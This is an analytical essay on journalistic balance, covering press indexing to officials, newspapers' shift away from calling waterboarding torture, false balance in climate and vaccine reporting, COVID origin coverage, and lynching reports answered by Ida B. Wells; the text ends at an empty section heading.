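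One newspaper's coverage of one policy can't establish a general rule, but Robinson (2001), in *Theorizing the Influence of Media on World Politics*, cites two larger studies, one of foreign crises from 1945 to 1991 and one of American military interventions after Vietnam. Both found that the news rarely went beyond the official debate in Washington. Robinson objects that journalists who depend on officials as sources may still influence those officials. After Safer's report, for example, American commanders ordered troops to show more restraint in civilian areas. This objection limits what indexing can explain about the power of the press, but leaves its account of which views reach the news largely intact.

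### Waterboarding and the word "torture"

In waterboarding, interrogators make a prisoner feel that he is drowning, often by pouring water over a cloth on his face. In 1947 an American military commission sentenced a Japanese defendant to 30 years' hard labour for crimes that included using water torture on American prisoners. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA waterboarded terrorism suspects. The Bush administration maintained that this was not torture, disputing what American law and newspapers had treated as settled.

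In *Torture at Times*, a Harvard student paper, Desai, Pineda and colleagues (2010) studied how the four American newspapers with the highest daily circulation described the practice in their own voice. They searched archives through the end of 2008, going back to 1851 for the *New York Times* and 1881 for the *Los Angeles Times*, and coded 668 articles from 14,589 search results. The table gives the share of news articles that called the practice torture or implied that it was.

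| Newspaper | Earlier coverage | Coverage during the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 44 of 54 (81.5%), 1931–99 | 2 of 143 (1.4%), 2002–08 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 26 of 27 (96.3%), 1935–2001 | 3 of 63 (4.8%), 2006–08 |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | Too few articles to compare | 1 of 63 (1.6%), 2005–08 |
| *USA Today* | None | 0 of 18, 2004–08 |

One of the two later *Times* articles was about Chile, and the *Journal*'s single article was about communist East Germany. Over the whole period, the *Times* used or implied the word "torture" in 28 of 33 articles about waterboarding by other countries, and in 16 of 208 about waterboarding by the United States. The *Times* mostly wrote "harsh" instead, while *USA Today* preferred "controversial".

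The earlier consensus was shorter than the nearly one hundred years that Desai and colleagues suggest. Between 1901 and 1925, a period that included reports of American soldiers using the "water cure" on Filipinos, the *Times* called the practice torture or implied that it was in only 10 of 84 articles. Consistent use of the word dates from the 1930s. This usage looks less like a principle that editors abandoned in 2004 than a sign that they had always found it easier to call the practice torture when foreigners did it.

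The earlier percentages may also be too high. Before 2004 people often called the practice "water torture", so a reporter could be counted as judging it just by using its name. One of the students' examples of a paper using the word in its own voice is a 1983 sentence about a Texas jail. But that sentence says former inmates "testified that they were tortured", which attributes the claim to them. The change of name can't explain the whole shift, though, because opinion writers in the *Times* had the same new name available, and 29 of their 59 pieces after 2002 still called waterboarding torture or implied it.

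In a 2009 column, Clark Hoyt, who examined readers' complaints as public editor of the *New York Times*, discussed its editors' choice not to call waterboarding "torture". Desai and colleagues summarise him as saying that journalists who label a practice while its classification is unclear irresponsibly pre-empt the debate. After the Harvard study of newspapers' waterboarding coverage came out, a *Times* spokesman said that when using a word amounts to taking sides in a political dispute, the paper generally gives readers the information and lets them decide. According to Adweek's *NYT Fires Back Over Harvard Newspaper-Waterboarding Study*, the *Times* also called the study misleading and pointed out that the paper's op-ed writers had often used the word "torture".

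The defence has some merit, because torture is a serious crime and careful papers don't declare people guilty before a court does. However, a paper can say that an act is torture without saying that a named interrogator broke a particular statute, and the *Times* had done so for decades when other governments were responsible. The spokesman's rule also lets a government reopen any question by disputing a word, as happened here even though nobody had discovered anything new about the effects of simulated drowning.

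Desai and colleagues reply that the papers' editorials show that the editors privately still thought waterboarding was torture. This doesn't follow for the *Times*, where different people run the newsroom and the editorial page. They argue more convincingly that dropping an established word just when the government objected to it was taking a side.

Of 66 *Times* news articles that used softer language for waterboarding, 30 also quoted or cited someone calling it torture. Human rights groups supplied most of these quotations in the first half of 2007. Politicians appeared more often from October, above all Senator John McCain, a Republican whom the North Vietnamese had tortured as a prisoner of war. Bennett's thesis explains why a senator's dissent would make reporters more likely to quote the word "torture", although they had already quoted human rights groups using it.

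In August 2014, Dean Baquet, then executive editor of the *Times*, announced that the paper would now write "torture" whenever it knew for sure that interrogators had inflicted pain on a prisoner to get information. He said that reporters had learned much more about the programme, that the word's legal meaning mattered less because the Justice Department had made clear it would not prosecute, and that the argument had moved on to whether the methods worked. Better knowledge is a good reason to change a description, but the other two reasons concern the state of the dispute, which had no effect on how painful waterboarding was.

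The timing doesn't suggest that the paper was simply following the White House. President Barack Obama called waterboarding torture in 2009, but the paper waited another five years to adopt the word, while prominent Republicans continued to reject it. Less than a week before Baquet's announcement, Obama told reporters that "we tortured some folks." Agreement from one party had apparently not been enough for the paper to treat the question as settled.

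### Gay Americans and Iraqi weapons

The opposite error is harder to notice in print because readers don't see the side that was left out. In *Straight News* (1996), the former television correspondent Edward Alwood traced how American news organisations covered gay people from the Second World War onwards. For much of that time, these organisations presented homosexuality as a crime, a sickness or a security threat, and seldom asked gay people for their views.

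In December 1963 the *Times* ran a front-page article headlined "Growth of Overt Homosexuality in City Provokes Wide Concern". It drew heavily on police and psychiatrists, and reported that experts believed homosexuality could be prevented and cured. In 1967 CBS broadcast an hour-long documentary that, unusually, let several gay men speak for themselves. But the correspondent, Mike Wallace, still told viewers in his own voice, as background information, that the average homosexual was promiscuous and incapable of a lasting relationship.

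By 1963 there was already evidence against the view that homosexuality was an illness. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had compared 30 gay men with 30 straight men, none of them in therapy. Experts who reviewed the men's personality tests without knowing who was gay could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and rated them as similarly well adjusted. Hooker's sample was small, and she had recruited many of the gay men through a gay organisation. But psychiatrists who called homosexuality an illness had largely studied patients who came to them for help, which is a worse way to find out whether gay people in general are ill. A careful science reporter could have treated the question as open at the time.

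The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders in 1973, and news organisations changed gradually. The *Times* did not allow "gay" as an ordinary synonym for homosexual until 1987. Treating homosexuality as an illness had also obscured the separate moral question of whether there was anything wrong with two men living together, which a psychiatric diagnosis could not answer. Balanced coverage in 1963 would have been much better than silence, but few editors today would think that gay people's right to live openly needs an opposing quotation.

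Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, much of the American press treated a factual question as closed, reporting as though Saddam Hussein certainly had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. In May 2004 the *New York Times* published an editors' note admitting that some of its coverage "was not as rigorous as it should have been". Its reporters had relied on Iraqi exiles who wanted Hussein overthrown, and American officials who favoured an invasion had often confirmed the exiles' stories.

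The note's most revealing example concerns aluminium tubes. On 8 September 2002 the paper's lead article reported that Iraq had tried to buy tubes that American officials believed were for enriching uranium. Within days its reporters learned that intelligence agencies disagreed, but the doubts appeared deep in an article on page A13, under a headline that gave no hint of them. The paper had official disagreement to report, but the sceptics were specialists in government agencies, while the president and vice-president were making the case for war. Bennett's version of indexing predicts that editors will give more weight to people who can decide the outcome.

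Rosen argues that political journalists also made a "category mistake" by treating the plan for war as consensus and its opponents as deviant. He thinks a case for war always belongs in legitimate debate, even when Congress supports it. This complaint differs from the one in the editors' note. Better checking could have shown that the evidence about the tubes was weak, but people who agreed about the weapons could still disagree about whether to invade.

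Hallin sees much the same pattern in coverage of the Iraq War as in coverage of the Vietnam War, with little criticism at first and more later, particularly around the 2006 congressional elections. He adds that journalists never treated opponents of the Iraq War as traitors, the way they had treated early opponents of the Vietnam War. Journalists seem to have treated deviant views less harshly this time, perhaps because some of the war's opponents sat in Congress.

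### Whether reporters had a better authority

In each case, newsrooms treated a question as open or settled according to whether people with standing, such as presidents, congressional leaders and psychiatrists, agreed on it. Their agreement could not make a tube suitable for enriching uranium, and it was not a moral reason to shun gay people. Agreement can help show where the evidence points, as it does among climate scientists, if the people who agree have examined the evidence for themselves and could safely disagree. Officials repeating the same exiles' stories had not examined the evidence for themselves, and members of Congress who feared looking soft on communism could not safely disagree.

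Reporters can reasonably defend their trust in officials by pointing out that voters elect presidents and legislators but not newspapers. Bennett once complained to Tom Brokaw, the anchor of NBC's evening news, that the networks had virtually dropped El Salvador after Congress united behind the country's new president in 1984. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent. On this view, journalists should report what the government does, and people who dislike it can vote for someone else.

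Bennett accepts much of this. He thinks officials normally deserve a privileged voice and should lose it only when their debate shuts out a stable majority of the public or their conduct looks improper. In those cases he wants reporters to give more room to polls, opposition groups and academics. He also thinks elections are a poor remedy, because voters can't punish a failure if the news gives them no reason to notice it.

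His exception works well for Nicaragua, where the public opposed the policy throughout. But it has reporters follow the public instead of officials, and the public may be just as wrong. The exception would have done little for gay people in 1967, when CBS's own survey found that most Americans regarded homosexuality with disgust, discomfort or fear. A majority of Americans also supported the invasion of Iraq when it began.

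The objection is strongest on questions of policy. Congress had to decide whether to fund the contras, so a reporter who gave extra space to its members was telling readers something important. But winning an election doesn't give a politician special knowledge of metallurgy or of what "torture" means. Reporters could have asked government specialists in uranium enrichment about the tubes. Reporters in the Washington bureau of the newspaper chain Knight Ridder did publish doubts about the case for war in 2002, relying largely on officials below the top ranks. To judge whether waterboarding was torture, editors had the post-war convictions, the definition in the United Nations convention against torture, and their own archives.

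Independent judgment can fail too. In 1963 the prize-winning correspondent Marguerite Higgins toured South Vietnam, rejected her younger colleagues' gloomy reports and wrongly concluded that the war was "going better than ever". Reporters therefore need to do more than think for themselves. They also need to show readers the evidence and say how strong it is.

Editors could also have caught some of these errors easily by applying the test of impartiality. An editor unsure whether to use the word "torture" in 2005 could have asked what the paper would print if Iran had done the same thing to an American pilot. She could have answered without deferring to the White House or to any theory of ethics. The test would have been less useful to an editor in 1963 who sincerely thought that homosexuality was an illness, because she would have denied that gay and straight couples were comparable.

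## False balance on questions of fact: climate and vaccines

An editor who stops deferring to officials must rely on someone else, and on scientific questions the obvious choice is people who have spent years examining the evidence. Yet news organisations have often treated these experts as just one side of an argument. In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, who denied that it was. Read refused and wrote in *The Guardian* that scientists had settled the matter as firmly as the link between smoking and cancer. The station replaced him with a virologist and held the debate.

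### What makes balance false

Terzian (2025) uses this broadcast as her main example in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*. She defines false balance as portraying a disagreement as if the parties and their positions had equal or comparable epistemic standing when they don't. Epistemic standing here means how much reason there is to believe someone on a question, given the evidence and that person's competence to judge it. So a debate between two economists isn't falsely balanced if economists are split on the question.

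To report a minority view at its proper weight, a journalist has to say both that it exists and how much support it has. The definition doesn't mention airtime, so a newspaper could run a full-page profile of Foster without false balance if it made clear that almost no climate scientist agrees with him. A long article that gives a dissenter only two paragraphs can still mislead if it introduces him as "another scientist" and doesn't say how few scientists share his view.

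That support has to come from evidence, which is easy to confuse with popularity. David Jordan, the BBC's director of editorial policy, told a House of Lords committee in 2022 that the BBC would need to address the belief in a flat Earth more if a lot of people held it. This is reasonable if he meant reporting that the belief had spread, since a popular error is news. But the number of people who hold the belief is not evidence that it is true, and a presenter who gave it more credence because it was popular would be creating false balance.

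To explain how audiences go wrong, Terzian imagines two art historians who disagree about whether a famous artist painted an unsigned work. Someone who knows nothing else about the painting should suspend judgment. If a newspaper reports the dispute but leaves out that one historian used a method nearly all her colleagues consider unreliable, readers will reason in the same sensible way and wrongly conclude that the question is open. By inviting Foster, the BBC likewise gave listeners a reason to think he was credible and the evidence was divided. Even if another guest rebutted his arguments, the invitation would still suggest that he was credible. Terzian therefore puts most of the blame on the broadcaster. Her argument works best for listeners with no other source of information, but by 2018 many people had heard about the scientific consensus elsewhere.

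### How often newspapers did it

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four leading American newspapers (*The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*) for news articles from 1988 to 2002 that mentioned global warming. They found 3,543 and read a sample of 636. In that sample, 340 articles covered the debate over whether human activity was contributing to the warming, and Boykoff and Boykoff sorted these into four categories.

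| How the article treated the cause of warming | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.65% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on human causes | 35.29% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubts about human causes | 6.18% |
| Human causes only | 5.88% |

In a typical example of balanced coverage, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in 1992 that some scientists believed carbon dioxide was dangerously overheating the planet, but that sceptics saw no evidence of anything beyond natural variation. Readers couldn't tell from this whether the sceptics were half the field or a handful of people.

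In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised human causes. That changed in 1990. By then government officials had overtaken scientists as the most cited sources, and they were often calling for more research before any mandatory action. Bennett's indexing thesis would predict this shift in coverage. Industry also contributed to it. In 1998 someone leaked a plan that oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups had drawn up at the American Petroleum Institute's office. They proposed spending $600,000 on media relations and judging their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Such spending is especially worthwhile when the evidence is lopsided and newsrooms follow a rule of balance, because a single quotable dissenter can then be enough for reporters to present two sides.

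Boykoff and Boykoff compared every year's coverage with much the same scientific consensus, although scientists became more confident over the period. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was certain that greenhouse gases would warm the planet but said that the warming so far could be largely natural. It first reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995. An article that gave natural causes equal attention was therefore much closer to the science in 1991 than it would have been in 2002.

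The two researchers also concluded that balance had skewed public understanding, but reading newspapers alone cannot establish that. John Fleck, a science journalist who writes the blog *Inkstain*, objected in *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) that surveys had repeatedly shown Americans accepting that greenhouse gases were changing the climate.

Coverage has improved a great deal since then. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), co-written by one of the original Boykoffs, examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that took a discernible view on the causes of climate change, 90 percent presented human activity as a significant cause, 5.6 percent treated human and natural causes as equal, and 4.2 percent denied or minimised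 the human contribution. The share of accurate articles was lowest in 2010, at 82 percent, soon after hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and highest in 2015, at 96 percent.

The fall from 53 percent balanced to under 6 percent somewhat exaggerates the change. McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, which the earlier study left out. They also counted an article as accurate if it merely took human-caused warming for granted, as in a report on a senator's plans for a bill to cut emissions. But the improvement looks real, even if its exact size is uncertain. A study of the years in between also found American coverage moving closer to the science in 2005 and 2006, and found no significant gap between British coverage and the science from 2003 to 2006.

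Terzian cites McAllister and colleagues as evidence that false balance persists, but they concluded nearly the opposite and called for an end to blanket statements that it dominates. They complain that researchers still cite the 2004 figures as if they described current newspapers.

The least accurate newspapers were Canada's *National Post*, Sydney's *Daily Telegraph* and Britain's *Daily Mail*, all conservative, with accuracy between 70 and 73 percent. In the *Post* and the *Mail*, articles that denied or minimised human causes outnumbered balanced ones by about two to one. A rule against false balance does little about such articles, because a columnist who thinks climate change is a hoax isn't trying to be balanced. McAllister and colleagues report that opponents of climate action have moved from denying the science to arguing for delay, which is harder to judge by asking scientists.

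### What balanced reports do to readers

Experiments can show whether the balanced format itself misleads people, which content studies can't. Several have used the supposed link between vaccines and autism. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper on 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Large studies found no link, and *The Lancet* eventually retracted the paper. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, specialist reporters handled most of the early British coverage and generally kept the paper in context. The scare grew in 2001, largely because of Wakefield but also because Prime Minister Tony Blair refused to say whether his baby son had received the vaccine.

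In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one presented only the claims against, one presented only the claims for, and one covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. Their belief that experts were divided appeared to explain their lower certainty, as Terzian's argument predicts. A companion experiment, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), used the same design with 320 undergraduates to examine both their beliefs and their intentions to vaccinate.

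Readers in these experiments learned about the experts only from the article. False balance would be more worrying if it also misled people who already knew how many experts held each view, which Koehler (2016) tested in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* In three of his experiments, each with 195 to 301 participants, people estimated the overall scores that a review website had given ten unnamed films. Critics had nearly all liked five of the films and had been lukewarm or divided about the other five. Everyone saw a table showing how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed or negative. One group also read excerpts from both the most and the least favourable reviews, labelled as such.

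People who read the excerpts distinguished the good films from the mediocre ones less sharply than people who saw only the table, even though the excerpts should have made almost no difference, since the table already counted both reviews. The difference between the groups was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. It was largest when Koehler asked people to rate each excerpt first, so that they couldn't skip it.

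In his fourth experiment, which more closely resembled news coverage, he showed 393 people a statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some people saw a statement on which the panel was nearly unanimous, such as the claim that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars (93 percent agreed and 2 percent disagreed). Others saw one that divided the panel, such as the claim that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38 percent agreed and 36 percent disagreed). In half the conditions, he added a short comment from one economist on each side.

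The comments made economists seem to agree less on the nearly unanimous questions, and made readers less likely to think that economists agreed enough on those questions to guide government policy. They barely changed how readers saw the divided questions. The effect on perceived agreement was modest, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in answers not explained by the experiment's other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.028).

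Even a small effect is notable here, because newspaper readers rarely get a table of exact percentages next to the quotations. Still, Koehler chose topics his participants were unlikely to have strong opinions about. Someone with firm views on climate change might dismiss the lone dissenter or might trust only him, and results on films and carbon taxes can't show which reaction is more common.

### Reporting the weight of the evidence

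The usual proposed remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting. The communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody, whom Koehler quotes, asks reporters to find out "where the bulk of evidence and expert thought lies" and tell their audience, while still describing the competing views accurately. A reporter who can't assess a climate model can still find out how many climate scientists trust it. But the reporter needs to know who counts as an expert, which may be difficult to decide when, for example, an astrophysicist has strong opinions about the greenhouse effect.

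The BBC moved toward this approach after its governing body, the BBC Trust, commissioned the geneticist Steve Jones to review its science coverage. In his 2011 report, Jones praised most of that coverage but thought the BBC applied its impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention. He parodied the result as a debate in which a mathematician says two plus two is four, an activist insists on five, and the presenter concludes the answer is probably about 4.5. The BBC set up workshops on the problem for its journalists. In a 2014 follow-up, the Trust asked them to establish where "the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and to make it clear to audiences.

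The workshops didn't solve the problem. In August 2017 the BBC's *Today* programme let Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer, claim unchallenged that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous decade. The broadcasting regulator Ofcom found that the BBC had broken accuracy rules. In September 2018, a few weeks after the Cambridgeshire debate, Fran Unsworth, the BBC's director of news, sent staff new guidance on climate change, which the website Carbon Brief published. In it, the BBC conceded that it got its coverage wrong "too often" and told journalists that they could be impartial without including outright deniers, just as a football report doesn't need someone to deny the final score.

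The 2018 guidance still allowed sceptics to take part in debates about how fast and severely the climate will change and what governments should do. The guidance was more useful than a general instruction to avoid deniers because it divided the topic into separate questions. A producer could treat the cause of warming as settled and the merits of a carbon tax as open in the same programme.

There is fairly good evidence that stating the consensus helps. In three experiments by Imundo and Rapp (2021), reading arguments from climate contrarians made people perceive less agreement among experts, even when the arguments were paired with the consensus view and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. People who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence showed no such reduction, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus than before. For vaccines, *Highlighting consensus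 among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports a similar result from a randomised experiment.

Different comparisons may explain why these results seem to conflict with Koehler's, whose participants knew the exact numbers and were still misled by the quotations. Koehler compared people who saw the numbers and the quotations with people who saw only the numbers, while Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement could undo the damage from contrarian arguments. A reader can learn a lot from the statement and still be slightly less sure than if the journalist had left the contrarian out. The order of presentation probably doesn't explain the difference, because Koehler varied whether the percentages came before or after the comments and found no effect on how much agreement people perceived.

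Imundo and Rapp wrote that journalists who state the evidence strongly can include fringe voices, "if that's considered an important goal", according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021). Koehler's results suggest that including them does some harm, so a reporter should have a reason to do it, such as the dissenter's influence on policy.

How journalists convey the weight of evidence also matters. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people mock television debates about a vaccine for an invented disease. In some debates three advocates of vaccination faced three opponents, and in others five advocates faced one. The researchers found no evidence that the five-to-one majority protected viewers' attitudes to the vaccine. A written warning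 about false balance, which some viewers read before the debate, did reduce the damage to those attitudes. Viewers may not treat the number of speakers on each side as information about the science, so a producer who invites extra scientists probably needs to explain why. The researchers limit their conclusion to highly educated people such as university students.

An AI assistant can easily reproduce the format that misled Koehler's participants. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the assistant might state the consensus and then list arguments for and against the link. The statement of consensus would correspond to the table in the experiment, and the lists to the two opposing comments. These experiments haven't shown that the effect carries over to chatbots, but it would be safer to explain why scientists rejected the link than to list arguments for it.

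### When experts close a question too early

Weight-of-evidence reporting works badly if the experts are wrong, or if reporters mistake a few confident experts for the whole field. In *Climate journalism is broken*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues that the campaign against false balance has already done harm by removing legitimate disagreement from climate reporting and leaving only voices that suit the preferred story. He notes that a 2021 study of a Pacific Northwest heatwave, released as a preprint without peer review, received eight times as much coverage as the most-covered peer-reviewed climate paper of 2020. This is a fair criticism of how editors choose studies, but it mostly shows that they like dramatic findings about current events. Showing that they shut out qualified critics would take different evidence.

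Sulzberger also cites the early coverage of where COVID-19 came from, which is a much stronger case. In February 2020 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, suggested that the virus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. The *Washington Post* said in a headline that he was repeating a "conspiracy theory that was already debunked". In 2021 the paper removed "conspiracy theory" and "debunked", explaining that nobody had determined the origin of the virus, either when the headline ran or since.

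Reporters did have experts to cite. That same February, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. In March, five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. But 27 signatures could not show what most experts in the field believed. The *Lancet* statement also did not disclose that its organiser, Peter Daszak, led an organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Private messages that became public in 2023 showed that some of the *Nature Medicine* scientists had taken the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously than their paper suggested.

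Journalists also often conflated the theory that somebody had engineered the virus, possibly as a weapon, with the theory that a natural virus had escaped by accident from a laboratory studying it. Genetic evidence against engineering does little to rule out an accident. A reporter who had separated the two theories, as the BBC's guidance separated the questions within climate change, would have found it hard to justify calling both "debunked".

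In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that natural and laboratory origins of COVID-19 both remained viable. The 168 experts in a survey published in 2024 by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 percent and a research-related accident 21 percent. The CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. In June 2025 advisers to the World Health Organization judged that the available evidence favoured spillover from animals, though they couldn't rule out a laboratory leak.

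A theory that experts give a one-in-five chance doesn't deserve equal space, but no careful reporter would call it debunked. To that extent, the episode supports reporting the weight of the evidence more precisely. But more precise reporting doesn't fully answer the objection. A conscientious reporter who looked up virologists' published opinions in March 2020 would have found them nearly unanimous, and wouldn't have known about their private doubts. She could only have noticed that the agreement was only weeks old, that the Chinese authorities controlled much of the relevant evidence, and that scientists had reasons to avoid sounding like President Trump's allies.

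Those signs distinguish the case from climate change. Thousands of researchers have tested the human contribution to warming over several decades, using independent measurements, and wealthy companies would gladly have publicised a refutation. Agreement that has survived such scrutiny is strong evidence. Journalists should trust a recent consensus less and say how recent it is.

### Whether moral questions have experts to count

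So the repair requires that experts' agreement can be counted and that it is evidence of the truth. Climate scientists' agreement meets both conditions on the cause of warming, but it doesn't meet the second on every question about the climate. Boykoff and Boykoff overlooked this in another part of their study. They found that 78 percent of 367 articles about what to do about warming gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious, voluntary measures to urgent, mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, on the grounds that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action.

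*Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a post on Fleck's blog, correctly objected that this confuses what the science shows with what ought to be done. A climate scientist can estimate how much warming a carbon tax would prevent and how many people would otherwise lose their homes. Whether people alive today should pay for that benefit, and how much, depends partly on what they owe to people who aren't born yet, which science can't measure. The science still rules out some positions, such as opposing the tax on the grounds that carbon dioxide has no effect on the climate. It also makes the case for action look very strong to anyone who accepts the moral premise that avoiding mass suffering is worth a moderate cost.

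Moral philosophers are the nearest thing to experts on such premises. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, about 82 percent said that a first-trimester abortion was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 13 percent said it was not. About 75 percent considered capital punishment impermissible. The abortion figure is close to the 86 percent agreement among economists that Koehler classed as high consensus. Yet few editors would report on that basis that philosophers had settled the question of abortion.

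Their reluctance is mostly reasonable. If climate scientists were wrong about carbon dioxide, temperatures would eventually show it, but it's hard to say what observation would show that most philosophers were wrong about abortion. Philosophers may also have held their moral views before entering the field, in which case the count partly reflects who chose philosophy. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas swayed their verdicts about as much as it swayed other people's.

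Moral expertise still has value. Philosophers are trained to notice when someone applies a principle to strangers but not to friends, and an argument that has survived decades of their criticism deserves more respect than one that hasn't. But a reporter can't treat agreement among philosophers the way she treats agreement among climate scientists. Journalists have also gone wrong by deferring to a profession that claimed authority over a moral question, as newspapers did in 1963 when they let psychiatrists speak for and about gay people.

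Newspapers treat some moral questions as settled, with good reason. An editor who prints that slavery was wrong isn't relying on a survey of philosophers, and she wouldn't change the sentence if a new survey found them evenly split.

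## Balance on moral questions: lynching, segregation and civil rights

Lynching should have been as easy for editors to judge as slavery. A lynch mob kills someone without a trial, usually claiming to punish a crime, and in most years of the 1890s mobs killed more than a hundred Black Americans. Leading Northern papers disapproved, and in 1894 *The New York Times* called white lynch mobs "savages", according to Poynter (2017). Yet its reports of particular lynchings could be badly wrong, more because of whom its reporters believed than because of its opinion of mobs.

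### Ida B. Wells and the mob's version

The media historian David Mindich examined these reports in his book *Just the Facts*. According to its publisher, Open Road Media, he divides journalistic objectivity into five parts, including balance, and gives each a chapter. ThinkProgress' *The dark history of how false balance journalism enabled lynching*, a polemical essay that draws on the book, summarises his argument that elite papers set the crowd's wish for immediate justice against the horrific crime attributed to the victim, making the killing look morally ambiguous. One *Times* report said that two men "were hanged last night" and that "their crime was the murder of Mr. Benson Blake". Another described a man whom a mob had hanged as "the young negro who murdered Michael Tierney". The reporters didn't write "allegedly", although the mobs had killed the men before any court could convict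 them.

The account of the lynching victim's alleged crime in these stories usually came from the mob or its sympathisers, and nobody spoke for the victim. The stories look balanced because they report a wrong on each side, the alleged crime and the lynching. They would have been much better if they had given equal space to whether the victim had committed the crime.

Even Ida B. Wells, who edited the *Free Speech*, a Black weekly in Memphis, had assumed that lynch mobs were mostly punishing real crimes. Frederick Douglass, the most famous Black leader of the century, had also believed this for a time. In Hallin's terms, the victims' guilt belonged to the sphere of consensus. Wells changed her mind in 1892, when a Memphis mob took her friend Thomas Moss and two other men from jail and shot them. The *Times* got Moss's first name wrong and reported that the three had been responsible for "ambushing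 and shooting down" four deputy sheriffs.

Wells gave a different account. Moss and his partners owned a grocery that was taking customers from a white-owned store nearby. Armed white men gathered outside it and fired, the people inside fired back, and several of the white men were wounded. Later histories describe some of those men as deputies in plain clothes, so the *Times* may have identified them correctly. But it didn't tell its readers about the rival store, or why men inside a shop at night might have taken the deputies for a mob.

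After this Wells began to investigate other lynchings, often travelling to where they had happened. When the Associated Press reported that one victim had raped a seven-year-old girl, she found that the "girl" was 17 and had been in the man's own cabin, which suggested a consensual relationship. In her 1892 pamphlet *Southern Horrors*, she also used evidence that white readers would find hard to dismiss, the *Chicago Tribune*'s count of 728 lynchings of Black people over eight years. She pointed out that the mobs had accused only about a third of the victims of rape, the crime that supposedly explained lynching.

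Wells wasn't neutral about lynching, and she campaigned against it in Britain and the United States. The Centre for Free Expression (2023) observes that mainstream outlets today would forbid a reporter to also be a campaigner, and the Associated Press fired Emily Wilder for much less. Wells repeatedly stressed that her facts were impartial. The Centre suggests that she may have done this partly to defend her credibility, but her motive doesn't affect whether her facts were correct, including whether the woman in the cabin was seven or 17. Her work is good evidence for Kovach and Rosenstiel's view that objectivity is a quality of the reporting method, and for Rosen's view that a reporter can have a declared position and still be right.

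The *Times* treated her position as a reason to distrust her. One of its correspondents complained that she mixed dubious material with "sensational charges", while admitting that the charges were "unhappily true in the main". A later editorial called her "slanderous and nasty-minded". ThinkProgress blames commercial pressure, since careful, dispassionate coverage wouldn't offend white readers. That may be part of the explanation, but the editorials suggest that the editors also believed what they printed. One described rape as "a crime to which negroes are particularly prone", and an editor who believed that would see little need to check an accusation.

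It's less clear how far the norm of objectivity was to blame. Mindich told the history programme BackStory that elite papers adopted objectivity in the 1890s to distinguish themselves from their sensational rivals, but Schudson thinks it became a moral code only in the 1920s. If Schudson is right, the *Times* reporters took white sources at their word out of habit, and the later norm did too little to change that.

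### Three faults in one news report

Critics often call all of this false balance, but the coverage of Moss's death shows three separate faults, which need different repairs.

One fault is giving equal weight to claims that are not equally well supported. Nobody disputed that a mob had taken three prisoners from jail and killed them, but the claim that the prisoners had ambushed deputies came from people with an obvious motive to make it. A reporter can correct this fault as she would when covering climate science, by saying how good the evidence is for each claim.

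Leaving out Black sources is a different fault. Wells edited a newspaper in the city where the mob killed Moss, and Moss had a family and neighbours. A reporter who interviewed them would have written a more balanced story. The press is usually accused of giving two sides too readily, but here it did almost the opposite.

The third fault is withholding moral judgment by describing the killing in the flat tone used for routine news. To fix this, an editor has to treat the wrongness of lynching as settled and let reporters say so in news stories.

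A paper can commit any of these faults without the others. The *Times* condemned mobs as savages while accepting a mob's account of the facts. A reporter who had interviewed Moss's widow, checked her story and printed it without condemning anyone would have served readers better than the editorial did.

Many papers sided with the lynch mobs, which was worse than any of the three faults. According to the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism's *For scores of years, newspapers printed hate, leading to racist terror lynchings* (2021), hundreds of white-owned newspapers incited lynchings and massacres over several decades, and often promoted the mobs' brutality in their headlines.

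### What newspapers apologised for

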